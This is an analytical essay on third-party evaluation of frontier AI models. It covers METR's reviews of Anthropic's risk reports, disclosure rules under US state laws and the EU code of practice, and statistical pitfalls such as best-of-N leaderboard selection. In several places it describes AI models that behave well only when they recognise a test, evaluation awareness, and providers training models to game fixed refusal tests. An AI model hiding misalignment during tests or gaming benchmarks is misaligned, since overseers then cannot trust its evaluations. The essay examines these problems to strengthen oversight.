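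Anthropic's argument consists of eight claims. It claims that its models are unlikely to have strong *covert capabilities*, meaning they probably couldn't do much harm unnoticed. It also claims that the expected harm from misalignment it knows about is low, and that severe, undiscovered misalignment affecting a model's behaviour everywhere is very unlikely. Other claims concern misalignment that appears only in certain contexts, the safeguards that would limit the damage, and whether Anthropic has thought of all the important threats.

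Some of the supporting claims are weaker than the conclusions. For example, Anthropic considers undiscovered, pervasive misalignment "very unlikely" on four grounds, two of which, taken alone, make it only "somewhat unlikely". Several modest pieces of evidence can add up to a strong case, but only if they don't share a flaw. Anthropic acknowledges one possible shared flaw, that models may recognise tests more often than it believes. A model that behaves well only when it recognises a test could make several kinds of evidence misleading at once.

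Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, gave METR's assessment on 20 October. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk was low, but mainly because the models had limited capabilities. They gave less weight to the safeguards and the alignment training, which is meant to give a model the intended aims. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk if there were one.

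The reason for METR's agreement determines how long a reader can rely on it. METR agreed mainly because the model's capabilities were limited, and that argument weakens with each more capable model. If METR had agreed because the alignment training worked, the judgement might have carried over to a later model trained the same way. A developer that quoted the review in a stronger model's system card might be using a conclusion that had already lost its main support, even if the training and safeguards hadn't changed.

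The review was also fairly light. Jurkovic and colleagues relied only on the internal version of the risk report, because METR had agreed to the work before Anthropic announced the new access. They did not inspect Anthropic's systems. But the internal version contained examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public one, and these led METR to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Someone with only the public report could not have reached that view independently.

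Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it. According to METR, Anthropic did neither, and METR made small changes after feedback but changed no conclusions during Anthropic's check before publication. Even an unused veto matters, because readers see the reviews that companies allow and might never learn about one that a company blocked.

### How a disclosure could quote the review

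These invented sentences show how differently a system card, or a critic of the company, could use the same review.

| Sentence | Is it faithful? |
|---|---|
| "METR reviewed our assessment and agreed that the risk was low." | True, but it omits METR's reason and its doubts |
| "METR confirmed that our safeguards keep the risk low." | No, because METR gave limited capabilities as the main reason |
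| "METR found the company's risk report far from adequate." | Misleading in the other direction, because it omits that METR agreed about the level of risk |
| "METR's best guess was that the risk from our July models was low, mainly because their capabilities were limited. METR read only our internal report, and did not think it could confidently rule out misalignment." | Yes |

The first sentence is the most worrying, because a developer could publish it without lying. Matching digests would show that the system card cites the right review, but software that compares a number in the card with a number in the record wouldn't detect that the card leaves out the review's doubts. An evaluator could address this by writing a short summary and agreeing to be cited only if the developer prints it in full, as companies already do with the auditor's opinion in their annual reports.

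An earlier METR review shows an even wider gap between agreeing with a conclusion and accepting the evidence for it. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the section of Anthropic's February risk report on the danger that models up to Claude Opus 4.6 would automate research and development. METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of a catastrophe was very low, but wrote that it would probably have disagreed based only on the evidence in the report.

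METR thought Anthropic's survey of staff about their use of Opus 4.6 was too small, and its questions too coarse, to reveal much about the overall risk. It also objected that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". Other evidence persuaded METR, including its own tests of the model and the absence of public reports that the model had automated any key field. METR agreed with the result, but it would be wrong to write that it "agreed with our analysis".

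METR published two versions of the May review, one for the report as METR first received it and one that anticipated Anthropic's corrections. It promised another update if the corrected report contained other changes that affected its opinion. A citation of such a review needs to identify the versions of both the review and the report it covers, ideally by digest. Otherwise a developer could correct its report after reading the criticism, then cite the milder review as though METR had never objected.

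### When readers get the conclusion without the evidence

METR had much more access for two documents that it published on 5 November. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) drew on a private version of the August report and extensive other non-public data. METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the July models were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. A system card that quoted only the finding of low risk would omit the possible threshold crossing, which might call for action.

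The companion document, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), considers how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster.

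| METR's work in autumn 2026 | What METR could see | What Anthropic redacted from it |
|---|---|---|
| October review on misalignment | The internal risk report only | Nothing |
| November review on automated research | A private version of the report and extensive other data | METR describes every redaction that was important to its conclusions |
| November assessment of research speed | The same high level of access | Most of the evidence METR found most informative |

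Three documents from one company don't establish a rule, but we should expect this pattern because an evaluator with deeper access has a better basis for its conclusion and also learns more secrets that the company won't let it publish. Readers can then check less of the reasoning themselves, which can leave them more dependent on the evaluator's judgement.

METR's terms reduce the problem by letting it disclose whether Anthropic used its right to redact and whether any findings depended significantly on the missing material. METR also listed important evidence that it could and could not discuss. Like the marked omissions that a good evaluation report needs, these disclosures show readers where the gaps are. Readers still can't judge whether METR interpreted the hidden evidence correctly, and METR itself warned that much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations.

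One detail that became public shows why someone should compare the private and public versions of a disclosure. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) notes that Anthropic's public report said AI had significantly sped up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered a true figure above two plausible. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

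The public wording was consistent with Anthropic's central estimate, so it wasn't false. But it presented the company as below a threshold when the estimate was uncertain and close to that threshold. Plover's record avoids this by giving an interval with its 89.6%, and a developer could do the same for its own estimates.

### Dependence, staffing and authority

SE Gyges argues that METR can't be a meaningful check on Anthropic, partly because of the personal and financial ties between them. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. It refuses cash from AI developers but accepts free use of their models for research, which SE Gyges values at millions of dollars. METR's recent funding includes $10 million from a RAND programme that had received money from Coefficient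 Giving, a grantmaker whose main funders are investors in Anthropic.

These ties are a good reason not to treat METR as an independent auditor in the accounting sense. They don't show that METR softened its findings. In 2026 it called its host's risk report far from adequate and published a complaint about a miscounted survey answer, which is some evidence against that, since a captive evaluator would be unlikely to do either. Still, readers can't see what METR would have written without the ties. SE Gyges suggests that an accounting firm publicly review METR for conflicts of interest. That seems a sensible test, and it would cost far less than replacing METR with an organisation that has no ties but knows less about AI.

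Size is another difficulty. SE Gyges puts METR's staff at about 35, while Anthropic employs thousands of people. An evaluator doesn't have to watch everything, since auditors routinely work from samples. Six people with good access could check a handful of important claims, but they could hardly vouch for a whole company. METR's earlier *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covered four developers, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, over a one-month assessment window. METR called it a pilot and confined it to the risks from misaligned AI agents used inside those companies, a much more manageable subject than safety in general.

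A developer could also truthfully announce that evaluators work in its offices before they have found anything, and readers might mistake that access for evidence of safety. EconoTimes reported a related comment from Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, that expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access. A system card should therefore cite what an evaluator concluded about a particular claim, and mention access only to explain how the evaluator could know.

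The hardest question is whether evaluators change what companies do. SE Gyges objects that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has, so METR staff know that the company could remove them. Laws that require audits could change this, and the letter's proposal for direct contact with boards would at least get bad news to people who can act on it.

Some evidence suggests that evaluators can influence developers without formal authority. Brundage and colleagues report that pre-release testing by the British and American government institutes found safety problems that developers then fixed, and METR expected Anthropic to correct its February report after the May review. These examples involve changes to safeguards and documents. It is less clear whether an evaluator's objection has ever stopped a developer from training or releasing a model, and the bank shouldn't assume that an evaluator had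 that power just because it was involved.

### Whether staff can speak freely

An embedded evaluator learns a lot from the company's employees, who know which logs to ask for and which results look odd. How much these employees share depends partly on what they think they are allowed to say.

A company that works with outside evaluators still needs confidentiality rules, and an employee could break them while trying to help. But if staff can't tell which conversations are allowed, careful people will say less, whatever the company intended. The evaluator may then miss a problem without knowing that anyone held back.

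In its letter, the AI Evaluator Forum asks for candid, private conversations with staff, but the letter's condition on retaliation protects only the evaluators. An agreement between a developer and an evaluator could also protect employees by listing what they may discuss, naming someone who can quickly settle doubtful cases, and forbidding punishment for anything said within those limits. The evaluation report could then state how many employees the evaluator interviewed, whether a manager was present, and whether those protections applied.

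## What do laws require, and when does a changed model need new evidence?

Laws in three American states require developers of the most advanced AI models to publish summaries of some safety tests, and a European code of practice commits its signatories to something similar. None of these rules requires the summaries to name an outside evaluator or identify the model version tested. European regulators can get much of this information privately. When a model changes, the developer often decides for itself whether the change requires a new report.

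The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, was the first of the three state laws discussed here. The New York State Senate's *Transparency requirements* (2026) reproduces a section of New York's RAISE Act, as amended in 2026, that repeats much of California's wording. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, or SB 315, became law in July 2026 and adds a yearly audit. The European Union's AI Act sets out general duties, and the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) gives developers one way to show that they meet them.

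| Rules | When they apply | Must the public account name outside evaluators? | Must it identify the tested version? | What stays out of public view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California | Since January 2026 | No, only the extent of their involvement | No | Summaries of risks from internal use; incident reports |
| New York | From January 2027 | No, only the extent of their involvement | No | The same |
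| Illinois | From January 2027, with audits from January 2028 | No, only the extent of their involvement | No | The same, plus the unredacted audit report |
| EU code | To developers that sign it | No | No | The full report on the model, which goes to the regulator |

### What a state transparency report contains

California and Illinois define a frontier model as one whose training took more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A large developer is one whose revenue, combined with that of its affiliates, was above $500 million in the previous year. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) describes all three state laws as very similar in scope and substance, apart from the Illinois audit.

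If Tern 2 and its developer meet these definitions, the developer must publish a transparency report by the time it releases the model. The report must include the developer's website, a way to contact it, and the model's release date, languages, output types, intended uses and restrictions. A large developer must add summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments, their results, and "the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved". The developer can put all of this in its system card. The required items don't include a snapshot name, a digest or the date of any test, so a developer could probably comply by writing that an outside firm carried out some of the tests.

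The developer could lawfully leave Plover's 89.6% result on the refusal test out of its report, because the laws are about *catastrophic risk*. California and Illinois define this as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve help with weapons of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime that the model carries out without meaningful human oversight, or a model's escape from control. The test's 500 requests were for help with crimes in general, and a request for help with a burglary or a forged cheque would fall outside this definition.

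Illinois goes slightly further than the other two states. A large developer must provide its summaries in a machine-readable format "to facilitate verification of model claims". But the Act doesn't specify the format or require the summaries to identify the tested version. Software could extract a refusal rate from such a file and compare it with the rate in a press release, but it couldn't determine whether that rate applied to the model the bank uses.

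The Illinois Act also has a timing gap. The summaries cover assessments under the developer's *frontier AI framework*, a published description of how it manages catastrophic risk. The Act takes effect in January 2027, but the duty to have a framework begins a year later. Large developers already need one in California, so the gap may make little difference in practice.

All three states forbid developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. If some of Plover's requests had concerned nerve agents, the developer might break this rule by knowingly presenting the February version's results as those of the released version. A signed record with the February digest would make that much easier to prove. The bank couldn't bring a case under the Illinois Act, because only the state's attorney general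 can seek penalties. These are at most $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

New York could close some of the gaps without a new law. According to MLex's *New York expands requirements of state's AI transparency law* (2026), the March amendments created an office within the Department of Financial Services to handle the new reporting requirements. The office's rule-making power, reproduced in Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1429* (2026), lets it consider further reporting or publication requirements that promote safety and transparency. That power seems to cover a rule requiring a snapshot name and a test date beside each published result.

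### What the states receive in confidence

Large developers must also assess the catastrophic risk from models they use internally and send the state a summary every three months or on another reasonable schedule. These summaries are exempt from public-records laws, so customers have no way to learn what they contain, even though a developer may use its most capable models internally for months before releasing them.

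The states also keep reports of critical safety incidents confidential. The New York State Senate's *Reporting* (2026) gives developers 72 hours to report an incident after they have good reason to believe it has happened. Illinois has the same deadline, while California allows 15 days after discovery. In all three states, developers must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

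The reporting forms must have space for the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved internal use. They don't have to include the model's version, and leaving it out would recreate the difficulty regulators had with Grok. A state office could ask the developer for the version afterwards, but by then the provider might have changed the filter or moved the alias. The yearly reports that New York and Illinois publish will contain only anonymised, aggregated incident information, so outside researchers won't be able to match an incident to a system card either.

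Developers can redact published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the original for five years. McCaslin and colleagues similarly accept marked omissions in an evaluation report.

### What the Illinois auditor signs

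The enacted Illinois law requires a large developer to hire a third party each year for "an independent audit of compliance with the requirements of this Section", which covers the framework, the transparency report and the ban on misleading statements. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, wrote that the auditor checks the developer's compliance, and Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) also calls it a compliance audit. The law firm DLA Piper called Illinois the first state to require third-party audits "of artificial intelligence (AI) models", but the enacted text supports the compliance description.

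The text also settles who sees the audit report:

- The auditor gets all the materials it reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of what the developer published. The developer can require the auditor to read them on its premises and limit note-taking.
- The public gets a high-level summary of the findings and a redacted copy of the report, within 30 days after the developer receives it.
- The state's emergency management agency and attorney general get the same redacted copy. They can ask for access to the report, but the Act again specifies "with redactions".
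- The developer keeps the unredacted report for as long as a frontier model is deployed, plus five years.

The Act exempts any unredacted audit report "in the possession of" the agency or the attorney general from public-records requests. The Illinois General Assembly evidently expected that the state might obtain such a report, perhaps during an investigation, but the audit provisions do not require the developer to provide one.

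The lead auditor must sign the report, which has to list everyone who worked on the audit, their conflicts of interest and the methods they used. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and payment can't depend on the result. In these respects the law requires more of auditors than of the people who test the models, whom the developer doesn't have to name.

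The signed report is an attestation about a company's conduct over a year, not about a test result. An auditor examining Tern 2's developer in 2028 could check whether the developer ran the assessments it had promised in its framework and published the required summaries. The auditor wouldn't have to repeat a test, confirm which configuration an evaluator had accessed, or check that customers still get that configuration. The auditor could truthfully find substantial compliance even if Tern 2's refusal rate had fallen to 70% since the last test.

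The developer writes the framework and so largely sets the auditor's criteria. If a framework promises only to "use third parties where appropriate", two auditors could easily disagree about whether the developer kept that promise. A promise to test each released snapshot and publish its digest would give the auditor something definite to check.

The audit could still help link published summaries to the underlying results. The same section of the Act bans misleading statements, so an auditor should arguably compare the two, at least for catastrophic risks. The auditor might then notice that a developer published a model's best score and omitted its worst. The bank would learn this only after the yearly audit, when the model might already have been replaced.

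### What Europe's regulator can see

The EU code is voluntary, and following it doesn't conclusively show that a developer complies with the AI Act. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the Commission could enforce the Act's rules for general-purpose models from 2 August 2026, for instance by requesting information or recalling a model.

One chapter of the code applies to all general-purpose models except some open-source ones. Signatories fill in a documentation form that includes the model's unique name and the names of its public versions. They must give this information to businesses that build AI systems on the model, which would probably include a European bank that built its own assistant on Tern 2. They must also update the documentation for new versions and keep the old documentation for ten years after the model goes on the market.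 A regulator investigating an incident in 2030 could therefore ask for the documentation as it stood in 2026.

The form also has a field for evidence of the model's authenticity. The code's examples are a secure hash if the developer distributes the model's files, or a web address if it offers the model as a service. Only regulators can see this field, and only on request. A web address isn't much use as evidence for a hosted model like Tern 2, because it stays the same when the provider changes the weights or the filter behind it.

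The code's safety chapter applies only to the most advanced models, those with *systemic risk*, meaning risks from their capabilities that could have a large effect across the European market. A signatory must send a Model Report to the European AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, by the time it puts the model on the market. The office gets it without redactions, except where national security law requires them. It must contain:

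- descriptions of the versions on offer and how their safeguards differ;
- all evaluation results relevant to systemic risk, with the methods and scoring;
- at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation;
- the system prompt;
- the conditions under which the developer's case for releasing the model would no longer hold.

This is much closer to the record the bank would want. The random samples let the office check the grading for itself, though five answers would reveal only gross errors. The last item resembles the expiry conditions in Plover's record. Some ambiguity about configurations remains. GovAI's *Requirements for Model Specifications in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* points out that a single model can have several system prompts and that the code doesn't specify which ones the developer must provide.

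Outside evaluators also have a larger role than under the American laws. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), signatories must have qualified independent evaluators assess the model unless it is comparably safe to one already assessed, or they can't find evaluators after reasonable efforts. The Model Report must include any available reports from these evaluators, as far as confidentiality allows, and explain why the developer chose them. A developer that used no outside evaluators must justify that.

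After release, signatories must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the most capable version on the market and to a version with the fewest safeguards. They promise not to retaliate against evaluators who follow certain rules, and normally can't delay publication of findings by more than 30 business days. This offers some of the protection that Abraham and Bucknall want from a safe harbour. But the developer sets the criteria for selecting evaluators, so a university it turns away gets no such access.

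The public sees far less than the AI Office does. Signatories publish a summary of the Model Report only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks, and they can omit sensitive commercial information. The summary needs only high-level descriptions of the results and safeguards. The bank might read that Tern 2 "performed well in external testing", while the AI Office had Plover's full report and a list of the versions. A business that builds on the model can request the additional information it needs to understand the model's capabilities and limits, and the developer should normally answer within 14 days. If the bank qualified, it could usefully ask which version Plover tested.

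### Federal proposals and classified results

The draft Great American AI Act would add licensed verifiers and require supplemental reports after major changes to a model. Licensing could give the bank a reason to trust a verifier it had never heard of, if licences required competence and independence. The supplemental reports would be more or less useful depending on what counts as a major change. If the term covered only new training, a provider could loosen Tern 2's filter without filing a report. The draft isn't law, so a developer can't yet cite a licence or a report under it.

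Test results under Executive Order 14409 are classified, so a public disclosure can't cite them. The government might have excellent evidence about Tern 2 that the bank can't use. If the classification rules allowed it, an agency could sign an unclassified statement that it had tested the configuration with a given digest on a given date, and leave out the score. The bank would then know that the configuration had been tested, but a developer shouldn't present the statement as a sign that the model had passed.

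### When does a change count?

The three state laws require a new transparency report for a "substantially modified version" of a frontier model, but they don't define the term. Each large developer must describe in its framework how it decides when a model has changed enough to need a new report. Tern 2's developer could decide that only a new round of large-scale training counts, while a competitor might include any change that affects safety tests. Each would have to follow its own rule, and readers could compare the rules, but a weak rule would be lawful unless it broke some other part of the law.

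The definition of a frontier model makes filters easy to overlook because it covers models trained with a certain amount of computing power, and a filter is usually a separate program. A developer could argue that changing the filter does not change the frontier model.

European law has several tests for changes that are easy to confuse. The AI Act defines "substantial modification" for AI systems, the products that people build with models. It is a change that the provider didn't plan for in its original assessment and that either affects the system's compliance with the rules for high-risk uses or changes its intended purpose. Those rules would normally cover a system that decides who can get a loan, but probably not an ordinary customer-service assistant.

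For general-purpose models, the Commission uses computing power to decide when someone who modifies another company's model becomes responsible for it as a provider. The underlying test, according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 27*, is whether the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission assumes that it does if

*C*(modification) > ⅓ × *C*(original),

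where *C* is the amount of computation used in training. The European Commission's *General FAQ* confirms that most fine-tuning will fall below this level.

Suppose training Tern 2 took 3 × 10²⁶ operations, and a software company that licensed its weights trained it further with 5 × 10²⁴. The company would be far below the threshold of 10²⁶. But if it didn't know the original figure and couldn't estimate it, it would have to use the fallback threshold for a model with systemic risk, which is one third of 10²⁵, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴. The company would be above that. Whether a modification makes a company a provider can therefore depend on what the company knows about the original model.

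The computing power used to modify a model is easy to measure, but it's a poor guide to whether an old safety test still applies. Changing the system prompt, loosening a filter, switching routers, adding access to a web browser or compressing the weights requires little or no training. Even training a model to stop refusing harmful requests can take only a tiny fraction of the original computation. Missing most of these changes isn't a flaw in an indicator designed to allocate legal responsibility between companies, but it would be a problem if regulators used that indicator to decide when to repeat a test.

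The safety chapter of the EU code has a better test for that purpose. A developer must update its Model Report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that its case for releasing the model has been materially undermined. Examples include further training, new tools, more computing power for each answer, new kinds of use, and serious incidents. The code also treats copies of a model with different tools or safeguards as different versions. If a deliberate change triggers an update, the developer must complete the update and a full risk assessment before releasing the change. For its most capable models, it must generally update the report at least every six months.

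A change to Tern 2's filter could count under this test only if the developer's case for release depended on the filter. If the filter was the main barrier to requests for help with biological weapons, loosening it would probably require an update. If it mostly blocked questions about fraud, the developer could reasonably conclude that the systemic risk hadn't changed. Either way, the developer makes the first judgement, and the word "materially" leaves it wide discretion.

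### Three triggers for new evidence

By contrast, Plover's record expires whenever the digest of Tern 2's manifest changes. This is safe but rather blunt, because fixing a typo in a system prompt would have the same effect as replacing the model. Abraham and Bucknall propose a middle option with three triggers, each carrying a different duty.

A *capability trigger* applies when a model's scores on a set of benchmarks move by more than a fixed amount, when its refusals on a fixed set of safety tests change significantly, or when it gains a dangerous ability. The provider would then have to repeat the full evaluation. A *drift trigger* applies when a model's answers to a large set of prompts shift beyond a chosen threshold while its name stays the same. The provider would then have to update its documentation. A *component trigger* applies when the provider changes part of the deployed system,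 such as the system prompt, a filter, the routing or the available tools. The provider would then have to log the change publicly within a fixed period, whether or not behaviour changed.

Abraham and Bucknall leave the choice of thresholds open. Suppose the capability threshold for Tern 2 is a change of five percentage points from April's result of 448 refusals on Plover's 500 requests. In June the provider loosens the filter. In September it trains the model further and points `tern-2` to the new weights.

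| | After the filter update in June | After the weight update in September |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals on the 500 requests | 431 (86.2%) | 405 (81.0%) |
| Change since April | Down 3.4 points | Down 8.6 points |
| Capability trigger | Not reached | Reached |
| Drift trigger | Not reached, because few ordinary answers change | Reached, because many ordinary answers change |
| Component trigger | Reached | Not reached |
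| What the provider must do | Log the change | Repeat the evaluation and update the documentation |

In June the bank would see the log entry and could decide whether to run its own check. It might accept 86.2%, especially since the 3.4-point drop could be due to chance. In September it would have to wait for a new evaluation or stop relying on the old one. Under the state laws, it might have received no notice of either change.

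The September column shows a gap in the proposal. Abraham and Bucknall's component trigger covers parts of the deployed system around the model, so the provider would have to log even a one-word edit to the system prompt, but their list doesn't include the weights. If the new weights had lowered the refusal rate by only four points since April and changed few ordinary answers, no trigger would have applied, and the provider could have replaced the model without telling anyone. Adding weights to the list would fix this.

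The threshold also has to allow for chance. If nothing had changed and each run behaved like a new random sample of 500 requests, two runs would differ by more than two points about 30% of the time, and by more than five points about 1% of the time. A two-point threshold would trigger many unnecessary evaluations unless the provider used a much larger test. A five-point threshold would avoid most of them but would miss smaller real changes.

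Those smaller changes can add up. If four updates each lowered the refusal rate by four points, it would fall from 89.6% to 73.6%, yet no single update would exceed the threshold. The provider should therefore compare each new version with the configuration the evaluator tested, not with the previous version.

A rule that applies to changes in both directions could also delay safety fixes. Suppose users discover a way around Tern 2's filter, and the provider tightens the filter the same afternoon. The refusal rate might jump by ten points and trigger a full evaluation. The provider shouldn't have to wait for the results before releasing the fix, so the rule would need an exception that allows it to test afterwards.

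### Can providers game the thresholds?

Abraham and Bucknall acknowledge that any threshold invites gaming. A provider that knows the 500 requests could train Tern 2 to refuse all of them, even though the model still answers them when they are reworded. The capability trigger would not fire, because the test would no longer measure what it was meant to. This can happen without deliberate cheating, since engineers who have to keep one score steady will pay more attention to it than to behaviour nobody measures.

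Abraham and Bucknall suggest changing the tests regularly, or letting qualified outsiders use questions that the provider hasn't seen. They expect these measures to reduce gaming but not eliminate it. New questions also make comparisons harder. If Plover used 500 new requests in June, it could compare the result with April's only by running those requests on the April configuration too. The provider would have to keep that configuration available, including the old filter, and Plover would have to trust that it had done so.

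The component trigger is harder to game in this way because it doesn't depend on a score. But the provider reports its own changes, so it could describe a looser filter as "improvements to our safety systems" or hide the entry among hundreds of routine routing changes. A more useful entry would name the component that changed and give its old and new digests.

A provider could also leave a change out of the log, and the bank would have no direct way to know. Behavioural tests might catch a large change. For smaller ones, it would help to require the provider to sign the log, because an inspector with access to the servers could later compare the filter running in June with the one in the signed entry.

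## Can a fully verified result still mislead?

A fully verified result can still mislead because the checks establish only where a number came from, not what a reader may conclude from it. Suppose the bank runs every check on Plover's April record. The signature is valid, trusted hardware has attested to the run, and the digests match the version of Tern 2 that the bank uses. The model did refuse 448 of 500 requests, but the bank could still be wrong about how its own assistant will behave.

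### The best of twenty

A developer often finishes training with several candidate versions of a model and has to choose one. Suppose it has 20, each with a true success rate of 50%, and tests each on 100 questions. Luck alone will spread the scores. Their standard deviation, roughly the typical distance from the average, is

√(0.5 × 0.5 / 100) = 0.05,

or five percentage points. If luck affects each candidate independently, the highest of 20 scores will on average be about 1.87 standard deviations above the mean:

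50% + 1.87 × 5% ≈ 59%.

Any one candidate would score 59% or higher only about 4% of the time, but at least one of the 20 would do so about 60% of the time. If the developer publishes the winner's 59% and an evaluator signs it, every statement in the record is true, yet the winner would average 50% on new questions. The usual 95% interval, about 49% to 68%, doesn't correct for choosing the highest score, because its formula assumes no such selection.

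A larger test reduces the effect but does not remove it. If 20 candidates for Tern 2 all had a true refusal rate of 89.6%, the best score among them on a 500-request test would average about 92%.

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, found this kind of selection on LMArena's leaderboard. They examined about two million comparisons and 243 models from January 2024 to April 2025. Some developers tested several unnamed variants at once and published only the score of the one they preferred. Meta tested 27 before releasing Llama 4, whose highly rated chat version people could not download. Google tested ten between January and March 2025, and academic laboratories tested none.

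Singh and colleagues entered Aya-Vision-8B on the leaderboard twice to see how much luck mattered. The two identical copies received ratings of 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. Two different versions of a larger model received 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, which makes these models and competes on the leaderboard.

LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* disputed much of this. It said that any developer could test as many variants as capacity allowed, under a policy public since March 2024. It also noted that the ratings of the two identical copies were within each other's margins of error. That is correct, but it doesn't answer the objection, because a developer that can try many times and keep the best score benefits from this kind of error.

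The size of the advantage is less clear. Using simulations, Singh and colleagues estimated it at about 100 points for 10 variants in one passage and about 50 points for 20 variants in another. LMArena objected that such figures depend on how much the simulated variants differ, which the researchers had chosen arbitrarily. Its own estimate was about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking towards zero as new votes arrive. New votes do remove the bias, just as new questions would for the winner of the 20 candidates. But developers usually copy a rating into a system card once, so readers won't see it fall.

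Under its leaderboard policy as of April 2026, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, Arena still lets developers test several variants privately and sends those results only to them. If a developer then releases a variant, Arena marks its score as preliminary until enough people have voted since the release. A system card that cites such a score should repeat the word "preliminary".

### Registering a test before running it

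*Preregistration* means publicly recording a prediction and the planned experiment before running it. Reviewers can then distinguish a prediction from an explanation devised after seeing the data. According to *Reproducibility* (2025), places that publish AI research did not require it. Scientists in other fields report that it can cause stress and lengthen projects, though they generally recommend it.

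For safety tests, *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) recommends that, before deciding whether to release a model, the developer register the kinds of harm, the failure rate the test should be able to detect, the sampling method and the decision rule. McCaslin and colleagues similarly say a report should state what results would have changed its conclusion and, for full credit, whether anyone registered that interpretation beforehand, in public or with a credible third party.

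The most useful thing to log beforehand to guard against selection bias is a promise to publish every candidate's score. Readers would then see the 59% beside 19 other scores, most of them close to 50%. Alternatively, the developer could pick the winner with one set of questions, and Plover could test only the winner with a second set that the developer had never seen. The second score would be free of selection bias even if the developer had privately tried another hundred candidates.

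Registration still leaves some room for judgement, because no scoring rule settles every borderline answer.

### A sound test of something else

The bank wants to know whether Tern 2 will serve its customers safely, and Plover tested whether the model refuses to help with crimes. Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, explains how an argument can fail between a test and a use like this even if every study in it is sound:

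Warr(*C*₁) ∧ Warr(*C*₂) ⇏ Warr(*C*₂ ∘ *C*₁).

Here *C*₁ and *C*₂ are steps in an argument, Warr means that the evidence for a step is strong enough for its purpose, and *C*₂ ∘ *C*₁ means taking *C*₁ and then *C*₂. In words, two well-supported steps don't necessarily make a well-supported argument.

One of Reynolds's invented examples concerns legal research. A model answers 90% of legal questions correctly when the test supplies the relevant texts. In a separate study, lawyers catch 99% of the made-up citations in a research tool's drafts. Even if both findings are true, they don't show that memos checked by lawyers are reliable. If the tool fails to find a decisive case for 20% of requests, and the lawyers' procedure doesn't include looking for missing cases, a fifth of the memos will still be seriously defective.

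Reynolds suggests comparing five features wherever one study is supposed to connect to the next. For Tern 2, the comparison might look like this.

| Feature | Plover's test | The bank's assistant | How far digests help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object | Tern 2 with the provider's filter | The same, plus the bank's system prompt and a tool for looking up accounts | They cover only the provider's parts |
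| Population of cases | Requests for help with crimes | Mostly questions about cards, accounts and loans | Not at all |
| Conditions | One message in English | Long conversations in several languages | Not at all |
| Outcome | Whether the model refused | Whether the customer got correct and lawful advice | Not at all |
| Period | 2 April 2026 | April to September | They reveal changes to the provider's parts, but not new tricks that users discover |

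The bank can learn about most of these differences by reading Plover's report, but it needs other evidence to find out whether they matter.

Matching all five features may not be enough either. Suppose a study finds that reviewers catch 90% of errors across several systems. The errors of the highest-scoring systems might mostly be omissions of important cases, which reviewers tend to miss, while those of the weaker systems are mostly invented citations, which reviewers spot easily. The 90% figure would then overstate how many errors reviewers catch in the systems that did best on the benchmark.

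A total can also hide changes that matter to one customer. Reynolds describes a dataset in which researchers added irrelevant text to benchmark questions. In a typical comparison, the average score moved by less than one percentage point, but scores on individual questions moved by nearly seven points on average. Similarly, a later version of Tern 2 could still refuse 448 of the 500 requests in total, but answer 20 about fraud that it used to refuse and refuse 20 about burglary that it used to answer. The bank would care a lot about the fraud requests, so Plover's record should link to the result for each request, with restricted access if necessary.

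Often the bank would do better to test its own use directly. Reynolds imagines a law firm that tries a research tool on 200 requests about termination clauses and 200 about notice periods. Lawyers check every memo and find one defective memo in the first group and 18 in the second. The firm could approve the first use and reject the second without knowing whether the benchmark predicted either result. The bank could run a similar trial with questions about lost cards and questions about loans.

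### A model that recognises the test

An attested score records what a model did during a test, but the model may have recognised that it was being tested. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i et al., 2026) asked 12 models to judge whether transcripts came from tests or from real use. The models rated a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one between 76% and 89% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Within each family of closed models, the newest did best.

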